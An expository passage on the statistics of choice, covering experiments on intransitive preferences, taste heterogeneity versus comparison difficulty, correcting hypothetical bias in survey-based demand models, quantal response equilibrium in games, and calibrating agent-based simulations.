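Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to show that individuals' choices form predictable cycles. The experiment used five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. In the dollar amounts of a 2007 replication, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Tversky expected some people to ignore the 1 in 24 difference in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the difference would be too large to ignore, so they would choose the better odds and complete a cycle.

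*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky tested 18 students, kept the eight who showed signs of intransitive choice, and had each choose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. By Tversky's test, five of the eight significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in that test in 1985, and their corrected version found a significant violation in one of the eight students. More accurate methods have since raised the number to three. Regenwetter and colleagues argued that weak stochastic transitivity was the wrong condition to test, because a person whose ranking changes from day to day can violate it. They tested the triangle inequalities instead. Six of the eight students violated at least one, but only one student's violations were clearly larger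 than chance would explain, and another's were borderline.

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students, without preselecting them, and added two new sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices. On Tversky's gambles, four students broke the inequalities, one of them significantly. On gambles with equal average payoffs, eight students broke them, but only the same student did so significantly. When the prizes were goods such as coffees or paperbacks, nobody broke them significantly. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations, but these came from choice probabilities drawn at random, many of which would break the inequalities by a wide margin, so the test would miss mild violations more often.

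Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, and reached a different conclusion. They fitted models in which a person weighs the difference in odds against the difference in prizes, or ignores differences below a threshold. In the three studies that didn't select participants in advance, the choices of 20 of the 77 people gave strong statistical support to a model that breaks the triangle inequalities. Only one of the 20 came from Regenwetter's data. *Risky decision making* discusses several of the later experiments and says that they did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. It seems likely that a minority of people have circular preferences among these gambles, and that the size of the minority varies a lot between samples.

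Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed gambles to tempt people into choosing in a circle, starting from a paradox that this example illustrates. Gamble A pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average, but A pays more than B, B pays more than C, and C pays more than A, each five times out of nine. Anyone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna report that for some sets of gambles a circle was the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered explanations based on consistent but variable preferences.

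Someone whose preferences aren't circular can also break the triangle inequalities if some options are hard to compare. A person who firmly ranks A above B and B above C, but finds A and C hard to compare, might choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Hard comparisons can't explain choices that also violate weak stochastic transitivity, because the person would still choose the option they prefer more than half the time. Three of Tversky's eight students probably broke both conditions, so neither changing rankings nor hard comparisons alone can explain their choices.

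### Hard comparisons or different people?

Economists have recently used choice data to measure how complex a comparison is. Choosing between two laptops that differ only in colour is easy, but choosing between laptops with different screens, speeds and operating systems is hard, even if one is clearly better overall. A common model divides the utility difference by a difficulty *c* that is specific to the pair:

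*P*(A over B) = *F*((u(A) − u(B))/*c*(A, B)).

Researchers usually fit stochastic choice models to the pooled answers of many people, as if one person had given them all. Si (2026) shows in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that differences in taste between people can then look like difficulty in choosing.

In the snack experiment that Clithero published in 2018, 84% of people chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 84% for the last pair. KitKat and Fruit Snacks might be hard to compare. But the same figures arise if everyone has a fixed ranking and always follows it:

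| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si compares two explanations. In one, everybody has the same utilities, but some pairs are harder to compare than others. In the other, people have different utilities, and each person's choice probabilities depend only on where the options lie on their own utility scale. To test the second explanation, Si works out every set of choice probabilities that one such person could have, and every average that a mixture of such people could produce. The test compares the observed shares with the nearest possible average, much as Kitamura and Stoye's test did for household spending.

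Si applied the method to two data sets. In Clithero's, 31 people chose once from each of the 136 possible pairs of 17 snacks. The other contains 192,000 judgements about which of two distorted images looked more like an original. Si checked every group of three, four or five options and counted how many contradicted each explanation.

| Data | Options in group | Same utilities, equal difficulty | Same utilities, varying difficulty | Different utilities, equal difficulty |
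|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 3 | 41.8% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Snacks | 4 | 85.6% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Snacks | 5 | 99.0% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Images | 3 | 29.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Images | 4 | 70.0% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Images | 5 | 92.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

Differences in taste fit better than differences in difficulty, even though they allow fewer sets of choice probabilities. With five options, a mixture of people with different utilities can produce 4.8% of all possible sets, compared with 11.7% for one set of utilities with varying difficulty. Si concludes that differences in taste alone are enough to explain the violations in both data sets, so the violations are not evidence of complexity.

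The raw counts exaggerate how badly the other explanations do. With 31 people per pair, the standard error of a share is up to nine percentage points, so some violations in the snack data must be sampling error. Si's statistical test covers only mixtures of people, and Si says an equally reliable test for a single shared set of utilities doesn't exist yet. The results also don't show that all comparisons are equally easy, only that pooled choices between pairs can't reveal the difference in these two cases.

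Clithero's participants also compared each snack with the same chocolate bar ten times, and their answers support the idea that tastes differ. For both Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times. Nine of them always ranked Fruit Snacks above the bar and M&M's below it, and six always did the opposite.

Like the shares in the two towns, pooled data on pairs can't show how much of the variation lies within each person. Si proves that, with up to six options, a population of noisy people with different utilities can produce exactly the same choice shares as a population of people who each always follow a fixed ranking. To find out whether KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare, a researcher would have to offer that pair to the same people several times.

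## Adjusting a survey-based model to observed behaviour

A model fitted to a discrete choice experiment predicts which option people will choose in a survey. A clinic that uses the model to decide how many nurses to hire needs to know how many patients will actually come, which is often far fewer than the survey choices suggest. Economists call the difference between stated and actual choices hypothetical bias.

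Respondents don't have to pay for what they tick, and some want to look generous or sensible. The card tells every respondent about the clinic, whereas some real patients never hear of it and others never get round to booking. People who agree to take part may also be keener than those who don't. All of this raises predicted uptake. Buckell and Hess (2019), in *Stubbing out hypothetical bias*, describe a different error. A card leaves out many of the things that influence a real choice, so respondents may react more strongly to a price change than they would in a shop.

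### The size of the gap

*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) combined 131 studies that compared hypothetical answers with spending in a more realistic setting, such as a classroom laid out as a shop. On average, people said they would spend about twice as much as they actually spent (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). Hu thinks even this could be an underestimate, because the "real" spending also took place in experiments.

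*The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, by Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, collects 159 comparisons of hypothetical and real willingness to pay from 50 papers. Stated amounts averaged 3.2 times the actual ones, but the ratio ranged from 0.7 to 11.8. A pooled estimate that gives more weight to precise comparisons was 1.79. For studies that compared the shares of people willing to pay, the pooled odds ratio was 2.37. At that ratio, predicted uptake of 30% would correspond to actual uptake of about 15%. The hypothetical and real halves of a comparison often differed in design, which may explain some of the gap.

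Kanya and colleagues included only surveys that asked people directly what they would pay. Penn and Hu found less bias in choice experiments, but some remains. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) report in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* that slightly more than half of the studies that looked for it in such experiments found clear bias. The rest were split between insignificant and mixed results.

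Few studies follow the same people from the survey to the real choice. In *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015) asked Dutch parents of newborn babies to choose between hypothetical situations for vaccinating the child against hepatitis B. Four weeks later, they offered the actual vaccine to parents who had agreed to a follow-up. Among the 247 parents with both survey answers and a real decision, the model predicted that 91% would accept, and 84% did. It predicted the choices of about 80% of parents correctly, slightly fewer than the 84% it would have got right by predicting that everyone would accept.

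The seven-point gap is small, but only 27% of the respondents could be followed up, and they were better educated and more favourable to vaccination than the rest. The real offer also differed from the survey because an ethics board had required a letter stressing that insurance would cover any harm from the study, which may have put some parents off.

Some surveys need no correction. *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2020) reports a model of flu vaccination among 377 people that predicted total uptake correctly once it allowed people to differ in both taste and noise.

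### Two corrections with the same total

Suppose a survey model predicts that 30% of people will use a new service, but only 12% do. If not using the service has a utility of zero, the logit gives the service a utility of ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85 based on the survey and ln(0.12/0.88) = −1.99 based on actual uptake.

One way to restore the match is to add a constant of −1.15 to the service's utility. Choice models usually have a constant for each option, which represents the average effect of everything the model doesn't measure. Lowering this constant implies that the service is less attractive than the survey suggested, by the same amount for everyone.

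The other way is to multiply the service's whole utility by 2.35, which also gives −1.99. This changes the scale and implies that real choices are less noisy than survey answers. Most respondents preferred not to use the service, so with less noise the model predicts even fewer users.

Both corrected models predict 12% at the current price. Suppose each pound off the price raises utility by 0.05 in the survey model. The table shows what each version predicts when the price changes.

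| Price change | Survey model | Constant of −1.15 added | Utility multiplied by 2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 rise | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| None | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| £10 cut | 41% | 18% | 31% |
| £20 cut | 54% | 27% | 59% |

Multiplying utility also raises the effect of each pound from 0.05 to 0.12. Near the current price, a £1 cut therefore attracts 1.2% of the population under the multiplied model and 0.5% under the model with the constant. At many prices, a £10 cut would pay for itself under one model but not the other.

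The multiplier also cannot match every total, whereas a constant can. If the survey had predicted 60%, the service's utility would be positive, and no positive multiplier could bring the prediction below 50%. The constant of −1.15 assumes that everyone has the same 30% probability. If half the population had a probability of 50% and the other half 10%, the constant would have to be about −1.32.

Buckell and Hess describe how to find the constant when people differ. The researcher adds ln(observed share/predicted share) to the constant, recalculates the prediction and repeats. In the simple example, the prediction falls from 30% to 14.6%, then 12.3%, then 12.04%.

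### What data would decide

Determining both a constant and a multiplier takes two totals, observed at different prices. The service could offer £10 off in randomly chosen areas, so that the discount doesn't go only to places where demand is weak. If uptake there is 18%, the constant alone fits the data, and if it is 31%, the multiplier alone does. If it is 22%, a multiplier of 1.45 and a constant of −0.76 fit the data.

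If the 12% is known exactly, a sample of about 100 people offered the discount would usually be enough to distinguish 18% from 31%. If surveys exaggerate reactions to price, the right multiplier is below 1. Dividing the utilities by 1.43, a figure Buckell and Hess estimated for tobacco, would raise predicted uptake to 36%, so the constant would have to be −1.40 to bring it back to 12%. A £10 cut would then raise predicted uptake to 16%. Distinguishing 16% from 18% would take about 2,400 people.

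Researchers who can't vary a price can take an estimate of the price response from earlier market data and rescale the model's utilities to match it. Buckell and Hess did this with a survey of 2,031 American smokers and recent quitters who chose between cigarettes, e-cigarettes and neither. In the survey model, a 1% rise in the price of e-cigarettes cut their share by 0.46%. A published estimate for high-school students was 0.54%, so matching it required multiplying the utilities by more than 1. The estimate from the respondents' own reported purchases was 0.32%, which required a multiplier below 1. Buckell and Hess preferred the estimate from purchases because it came from the right population and the published one was imprecise.

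### Estimating from surveys and real choices together

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed a method in 1990 that fits one model to both kinds of data. In a simple version, the utilities are

real choices: *U* = *a*(real) + *βx* + ε

survey answers: *U* = μ × (*a*(survey) + *βx*) + ε,

where *x* stands for features such as price and time. The coefficients β are the same in both equations, but each source has its own constants. The scale μ is above 1 if survey answers are less noisy than real choices and below 1 if they are noisier. The computer looks for the values that maximise the sum of the two log-likelihoods. The researcher then forecasts with β and the constants from the real choices.

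Surveys and observed choices make up for each other's weaknesses. In real markets, faster journeys usually cost more, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of price. A survey can vary the two independently and can include services that don't exist yet. Observed choices show how many people actually use each option.

Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to a route with 26 trains a day, four of which had better carriages. Rail, bus and car passengers reported their actual journeys and then ranked the three modes under hypothetical changes. The combined model predicted that running 13 trains a day with the better carriages, instead of four, would raise rail's share from 73.5% to 77.4% and add about 290,000 trips a year. The model also reproduced the existing shares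 almost exactly, but the constants estimated from real choices guarantee that match, so it is not evidence for the forecast.

The method assumes that people make the same trade-offs in a survey as in real life. In this case, business travellers' real choices implied that they valued an hour at about 1,500 yen, while their survey answers implied 400. The combined model gave 560. The two separate estimates were imprecise, so the true values in the survey and in real life might be equal. But if 1,500 is right, the combined model understates the benefit of a faster train by more than half.

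Researchers can check the assumption by using Swait and Louviere's test for comparing two surveys to compare the survey answers with the real choices. *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo*, a guide from the software company SurveyEngine, advises against combining the data if the joint model fits significantly worse than separate ones. This is stricter than necessary, since a researcher can let one coefficient differ between the two data sets and share the others. The researcher must then decide which value of that coefficient to use for the forecast.

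The test needs at least two shared coefficients, because some scale will always make a single pair agree. Buckell and Hess's two sources shared only the price coefficient, which was 0.10 in the survey and 0.07 in actual purchases. A scale of 1.43 makes these equal, so the joint model fitted exactly as well as the separate ones. With a standard error of 0.38, the scale might not differ from 1.

The choice of correction greatly affected the forecasts. Buckell and Hess forecast how the share choosing cigarettes would change if e-cigarettes turned out to shorten the average user's life by five years instead of two. Across nine combinations of corrections, the share rose by between 5% and 18% of its starting level. The rise was 16% with the uncorrected survey model and 5% with the version they preferred, which adjusted both the scale and the constants.

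*Combining RP and SP data* points out that a popular way of running joint models in standard software treats all observations as independent, although each respondent answers several cards. As with ordinary surveys, a mixed logit that gives each person lasting tastes can account for the correlation between one person's answers.

### Reducing the bias in the survey

The most direct remedy is to make the choices real. The researcher picks one of a respondent's answers at random, and the respondent pays for and receives the product chosen in it. This works for apples or milk but is impractical for electric cars or new railways.

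A less expensive method, known as cheap talk, is to warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and ask them not to. Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's analysis such warnings reduced the gap by 41%, asking people how sure they were of each answer reduced it by 99%, and stressing that the answers mattered reduced it by 95%.

The 99% figure needs some care. Suppose 30 out of 100 people say they would use a service, and 12 of those 30 are very sure. Counting only the 12 gives the right total in the running example, but a looser cut-off might give 20. A researcher who chooses the cut-off that matches known behaviour has calibrated that survey, but the same cut-off may be wrong for the next one. Haghani and colleagues found no agreement on how to use certainty answers. In a study of flood protection, adjusting for uncertainty raised the amount people seemed willing to pay.

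Their review covers 56 tests of ten methods. About half of the tests had no real choices to compare with and counted a fall in stated value as a success, although a warning about overstatement could lower honest answers too. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better where the gap between stated and real values is larger, which suggests that they don't just lower every answer by the same amount.

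Other results in the review are mixed:

- Asking respondents to swear to answer honestly left stated values unchanged in three of four choice experiments.
- Giving people extra time to think about vaccines and other health choices cut stated values by up to about 40%. In a study of payments for better hygiene in Africa, it made the predictions worse.
- Reminding people on every card that they could choose nothing reduced or removed the bias for new food products, in a test with real purchases.

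In a separate study of a public good, the repeated reminder changed how many people opted in but had little effect on their trade-offs. It therefore acted much like a calibration constant, which supports the idea that surveys can measure trade-offs correctly even when their totals are wrong. But an ordinary survey of commuters got a trade-off wrong by underestimating the value of travel time. Questions built around each commuter's own journey, such as asking someone who had driven to work what they would have done if driving had taken longer, gave nearly the same value as real choices.

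Haghani and colleagues conclude that most of these methods help but none fully solves the problem. They recommend that every choice experiment use at least one.

### What a constant can hide

The main objection to calibration is that a constant corrects for whatever the model lacks without showing what that is. The constant of −1.15, divided by the price coefficient, is equivalent to adding £23 to the price, but nobody pays this amount and nothing in the model explains it.

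Suppose uptake is low only because just 40% of people have heard of the service. Of those, 30% use it, as the survey predicted, which gives 12% overall. A £10 price cut would then raise uptake to 17%, close to the 18% predicted by the model with the constant, so even the price trial would hardly reveal the mistake. But an advertising campaign that reached everyone would raise uptake to 30%, while the model with the constant would predict no increase. In a town where 80% of people already know about the service, uptake would be 24%, twice the model's prediction.

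*Magnitude of mode constants in transit mode choice* (2020) examined models for Philadelphia and Washington DC and found that the constants for services people reach on foot were large compared with the measured parts of utility. Buckell and Hess warn that if the observed shares are far from the survey's, the correction needed may be so large that the measured features hardly matter.

Defenders of calibration reply that leaving the constant unadjusted is usually worse. A planner who uses the uncorrected model expects 30% to come when only 12% will. The constant only has to stay roughly the same over the forecast period, and it probably will for a small price change next year.

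*Forecasting light-duty vehicle demand using alternative-specific constants for endogeneity correction versus calibration* (Haaf, Morrow and colleagues, 2016) fits models to US sales of midsize sedans from 2002 to 2006 and forecasts the market one and five years ahead. Including constants improved the forecasts of market shares, whichever method was used to set them. The paper also compares calibrated constants with a method that corrects for carmakers charging more for qualities missing from the data. The correction gave better forecasts one year ahead but worse ones five years ahead.

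Constants for new options are harder to set, because there is no observed total to match. Haaf and colleagues got the best long-term forecasts by giving each new car the constant of its closest competitor. The closest competitor is easy to identify for a sedan, but a city's first tram could take its constant from either the bus or the train. Hensher's *A practical concern about the relevance of alternative-specific constants for new alternatives* (1981) showed that forecasts for a new option are sensitive to whether it has a constant. *On Fitting Mode Specific Constants in the Presence of New Options* (2006) addresses the same problem in models that combine surveys with real choices.

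Such tests are uncommon. Parady (2020) reports in *Basic inference and validation in discrete choice modeling* that only 18.1% of 226 transport papers included any validation, let alone a test in another time or place. The service in the example could run one with little extra work if it opened in a second town. Its managers would keep the constant from the first town and write down their prediction before opening. If they predicted that 12% of people would come and 24% did, the constant would include the effect of something that differs between the towns. The managers could start by asking people in both towns whether they had heard of the service.

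## Games and simulations with many noisy choosers

Many choices depend on what other people choose, although a forecast for a new clinic usually treats each patient's choice as independent. A driver's best route depends on the routes other drivers take, and a household may be more willing to get an electric car once its neighbours have one. If those other people choose partly at random, a sensible person responds to their choice probabilities, and that response changes what the others want to do. Economists have worked out these mutual responses for games with a few players, while researchers who study whole populations mostly use computer simulations.

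### Matching pennies with a bigger prize

Rosa and Carl each secretly choose heads or tails. Rosa wins $1 if the two choices match, Carl wins $1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, neither player can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Here both play heads half the time, because an opponent could exploit a player who favoured one side.

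Now suppose Rosa's prize for matching on heads rises to $9. Even with the larger prize, she doesn't play heads more often in the Nash equilibrium. If she did, Carl would always play tails, and she would then do better to play tails herself. Carl changes instead, playing tails 90% of the time, which makes heads and tails worth the same $0.90 to Rosa on average.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, added noise to both players. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choices follow a formula such as the logit, given the other's choice probabilities, and the two sets of probabilities have to be consistent. If *h* is Rosa's probability of heads, *t* is Carl's probability of tails and μ is the scale, the conditions are

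*h* = 1/(1 + e^(−μ(9(1 − *t*) − *t*)))

*t* = 1/(1 + e^(−μ(2*h* − 1))).

Repeated substitution solves the equations. If the scale is 1 and Carl starts by choosing evenly, heads is worth $4.50 to Rosa and tails $0.50, so she plays heads 98% of the time. Carl's logit response is to play tails 72% of the time, which lowers Rosa's share of heads to 85%. The figures settle at 89% heads for Rosa and 69% tails for Carl.

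| Scale | Rosa plays heads | Carl plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 1 | 89% | 69% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% |
| 5 | 70% | 88% |
| 20 | 55% | 90% |
| No noise (Nash) | 50% | 90% |

At every scale between the two extremes, Rosa plays heads more than half the time. Real players did the same when McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber ran this game with prizes of 90 and 10 cents for six groups of 12 people. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reports that players in Rosa's role chose heads 64% of the time on average, with groups ranging from 61% to 68%. Players in Carl's role chose tails 77% of the time.

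No value of the scale produces both figures, though. When Rosa plays heads 64% of the time, the equations put Carl at either 51% or 89%. The logit version overstates how strongly people react to a bigger prize of their own, a problem Goeree and colleagues had also found in earlier data.

They address this by assuming that players are risk averse. With a coefficient of 0.43, a prize nine times as large is worth only 3.5 times as much. Without noise, Carl would then play tails 78% of the time, close to the observed figure, but Rosa would still play heads half the time. Adding noise with a scale of 4 (counting the small prize as one unit of utility) gives 64% heads for Rosa and 75% tails for Carl. With the same two settings, the predictions are 58% and 66% when the big prize is 40 cents, compared with observed averages of 55% and 68%. But only two groups played that game, and they chose heads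 46% and 64% of the time.

Goeree and colleagues estimated risk aversion separately from three sets of experiments and got coefficients of 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43. This consistency makes risk aversion a more credible addition to the model than if it had to be adjusted for every game. They also ran a game in which each player had a safe and a risky option. They proved that if players were risk-neutral, Column would choose the risky option at least half the time in any noisy equilibrium with independent, identically distributed errors. In all six sessions, Column mostly chose the safe option. The same people's choices between lotteries implied a coefficient of 0.31, and with this value the model's prediction was close to the observed play. The estimated noise varied much more between experiments, which Goeree and colleagues suspect reflects differences in stakes and procedures.

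### When small errors add up

Noise can move a group far from the Nash equilibrium. In an experiment on price competition, two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160 cents. The cheaper seller sold one unit, while the other had to match the lower price and sold a fraction of a unit. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the Nash price is 60 whatever the fraction.

Prices averaged just under 70 when the higher-priced seller sold a fifth of a unit, and 121 when that seller sold four fifths. Being undercut costs little in the second case, so sellers often set high prices by mistake, and a seller who expects high prices from the other has a reason to raise their own. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) report in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the logit version predicts 78 and 128. The researchers had estimated the scale in a different experiment, so these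 predictions are better evidence than a close fit to the same data would be.

### Can any data contradict it?

The main objection to quantal response equilibrium is that it can fit anything. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that some distribution of errors will reproduce any pattern of play in a single game, provided every option is chosen some of the time. This is true even if the errors must average zero and be independent of each other. Suppose a person chooses between options worth $1 and $2. The $2 option has no error, and the error on the $1 option is +2 nine times out of ten and −18 the rest of the time, which averages zero. The person then picks the $1 option 90% of the time.

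Nearly all applications rule this out by giving every option independent errors from the same distribution, so a better option always gets a higher probability than a worse one. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop the errors and place four requirements directly on the choice probabilities: every option has some chance of being chosen, probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, raising an option's payoff raises its probability, and better options get higher probabilities than worse ones.

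These requirements rule out most combinations of the two players' choice frequencies. If Carl played tails more than 90% of the time, tails would pay Rosa better, so she would play heads less than half the time. But then heads would pay Carl better, and he would play tails less than half the time, contradicting the assumption. Similar reasoning leaves only the combinations in which Rosa plays heads more than 50% of the time and Carl plays tails between 50% and 90% of the time, a fifth of all those possible. In a version where the loser pays a dollar, Goeree and colleagues calculate that the share is 16.7%. With one scale for both players, the logit allows only a curve within this region.

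Equal errors aren't always realistic, however. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and only the worst has large errors, with a variance of 10. A person will pick the worst option about a quarter of the time, because its error sometimes makes it look best, while the middle option will almost never beat the best one. Haile and colleagues add that larger payoffs may come with larger errors, and that similar options, such as the red and blue buses, probably have similar errors.

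They prefer to test the theory across several games, assuming only that the errors keep the same distribution when payoffs change. In one test, a researcher changes the payoffs and ranks a player's options by how much their expected payoffs rose. If the theory holds, the combined probability of choosing the options at the top of this list does not fall. Another test removes some of one player's options, in games where this doesn't change the other players' behaviour, and then applies the Block and Marschak inequalities.

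Such tests have had mixed results. In a series of matching-pennies games, *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) rejected the theory for the pooled data but failed to reject it for more than half of the individual players. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, let each player have their own utility function and error distribution, which cut the share of players for whom the test rejected the theory from 70% to 30%. The test can still detect violations, since it rejected the theory for nearly all simulated players who followed a rival one. If it wrongly rejects the theory for 5% of players who fit it, at least a quarter of the real players weren't in a quantal response equilibrium.

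The logit itself did badly in this experiment. Players made more tiny and extremely large errors than it predicts, and they chose the option at the top of the screen too often. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) presents a more flexible variant that fits nine of twelve experimental games better than the ordinary logit version and cuts the average gap between predicted and observed play by more than half. But Haile and colleagues warned about such flexibility, and *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) proves that a related model can also match any behaviour unless the researcher restricts what players may believe.

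### From a questionnaire to a simulated population

Equations like Rosa and Carl's become impractical for thousands of people who differ in tastes and know different neighbours. An agent-based model instead simulates each person on a computer, using a rule for choosing that can come from a survey. The survey in *A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (2021) asked people whether their next car would be conventional or self-driving. Each respondent saw three cards, drawn at random from 36, which varied the prices and the share of people in the respondent's social network and city who already had a self-driving car. Fitting a choice model to such answers estimates how much price and other people's choices matter.

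*Changing minds about electric cars* (2014) modelled its simulated people on individual survey respondents. A representative online survey of 675 Berliners measured how important various needs were to them, how they felt about each need, and how strongly they connected it with each possible action. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −1 to +1 and gave each respondent's values to one simulated person. They also sorted respondents into types of traveller, but only to compare the results. This method avoids assuming a shape for the distribution of tastes, but any careless answer becomes a permanent trait of a simulated person.

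Researchers with a mixed logit can instead draw tastes for as many simulated people as they like from the estimated distribution. In either case, the model calculates a person's utility for each option from their tastes and situation, and the logit formula turns the utilities into probabilities. If a simulated person has a 30% chance of choosing the electric car, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and assigns the car if the number is below 0.3.

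The program has to keep each person's tastes fixed and redraw only the noise. Suppose 10% of people would buy an electric car in a given year. If everyone has a fresh 10% chance each year, 65% will have bought one after ten years. If a tenth of the population is certain to buy and the rest never will, the figure stays at 10%. As with the two towns, a survey that asks each person one question can't distinguish these cases.

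Simulated surveys can check the survey method itself, because the researcher knows every simulated person's true tastes and can see any mistake in the estimates. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) fitted its simulated people's utilities to two real choice experiments. To estimate how readily each person follows others, it then gave everyone 15 cards, each offering two randomly drawn products and an option to refuse, and recorded the option with the highest total utility.

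### Why one run proves little

Suppose people decide every year whether to lease an electric car, and the car's utility is −2.5 + 5*m*, where *m* is the share who leased one the year before. A stable share has to reproduce itself through the logit:

*m* = 1/(1 + e^(2.5 − 5*m*)).

*Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) points out that a condition of this kind always arises when people respond to the expected shares of the whole population. It is the same consistency requirement as in a quantal response equilibrium. Here, shares of 14%, 50% and 86% satisfy it. The 50% share is unstable, because a share of 51% one year leads to a slightly higher share the next, and the share keeps rising.

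If a simulation of 100 people starts at 50%, luck in the first few years decides whether it ends near 14% or near 86%. A single run shows only one of these outcomes, and the average over many runs is about 50%, where hardly any run ends, so the researcher should report the whole distribution. Starting from 52%, a simulation of 100,000 people would almost always end near 86%, but one with 100 people would end near 14% in almost four runs out of ten. Simulating a city with a small sample can therefore make its future look much less predictable than it is.

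The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary and how precise the estimate must be. Estimating an average to within *d* with 95% confidence takes about (1.96*s*/*d*)² runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. If final shares vary with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, estimating the average to within one point takes about 140 runs. Estimating the chance of the high outcome in the 100-person simulation takes about 100 runs for a margin of 10 points and about 1,100 for a margin of 3. Researchers comparing two policies can save runs by using the same random numbers for both, so that less of the difference is due to chance.

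More runs can't reduce the uncertainty about the survey coefficients. The clinic survey's price coefficient was 0.081 with a standard error of 0.029, and a thousand runs that all use 0.081 would not reflect that uncertainty. A modeller can instead draw, say, 50 sets of coefficients from the range consistent with the survey and run the simulation 20 times with each set. Runs with the same coefficients differ only by chance, while the averages of the 50 sets differ mostly because of the coefficients and slightly because of chance.

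Suppose a researcher runs a simulation 20 times with each of 50 sets of coefficients. Runs with the same coefficients have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the 50 averages have a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the averages is 25, of which 36/20 = 1.8 comes from chance variation between runs. The remaining 23.2 comes from differences between the coefficient sets and corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A larger survey would reduce this part, but the 6 points would remain even if the researcher knew every coefficient exactly. With only one run per set, the researcher would see a combined standard deviation of 7.7 points and couldn't separate the two sources.

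### Calibration when there is no likelihood

A simulation needs adjusting to observed totals, just like an ordinary choice model. Maximum likelihood is usually out of reach, because nobody can write down the probability that thousands of interacting people produce a given history. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) uses the simulation itself in place of the formula. Suppose the observed share is 12% and the researcher wants to know the constant *a* and the social effect *b* in a utility of *a* + *bm*:

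1. Draw values of *a* and *b* from the ranges that seemed plausible beforehand.
2. Run the simulation with them.
3. Keep the pair if the simulated share is within, say, 2 points of 12%, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until there are enough pairs. How often each value appears among them approximates its probability given the data.

A narrower tolerance gives a better approximation but rejects more runs. If one draw in 500 is accepted, collecting 1,000 pairs takes half a million runs. Sequential versions start with a loose tolerance and tighten it in stages, drawing new values near those already accepted.

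History matching aims only to rule out values that can't be right. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models* (2024) writes the observation as the simulation's output plus two errors, one for the model's imperfections and one for measurement. The researcher runs the simulation at a few dozen well-spread settings and fits an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts the output at untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Each setting's implausibility score is the gap between the observation and the emulator's prediction, divided by the combined standard deviation of the emulator, model and measurement errors. Researchers usually discard settings that score above 3, run the simulation again at some of those that remain, and repeat in waves.

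Suppose the emulator predicts 20% for a setting, and the observed share is 12%. The standard deviations are 2 points for the emulator, 2 for the model's imperfections and 1 for measurement, which combine to 3. The score is 8/3, or 2.7, so the researcher keeps the setting. After more simulation runs at nearby settings, the emulator's uncertainty falls to 0.5 points. The score rises to 3.5, and the researcher discards the setting. If the simulation is random, the denominator also includes the variation between runs. An average can be a poor summary of a model with two very different outcomes, and *Calibrating a Stochastic Agent Based Model Using Quantile-based Emulation* (2017) emulates quantiles of the output instead.

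Vernon and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models*, report that a powerful form of ABC found no acceptable settings for an epidemic model with 22 unknowns, while history matching found the right region. They developed much of the history-matching approach, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. The result is plausible, though, because random draws rarely land in a small target in 22 dimensions. History matching can also discard every setting, a sign that the rules are wrong or the allowance for imperfections is too small, whereas a version of ABC that simply keeps the closest 1% of draws always accepts some settings.

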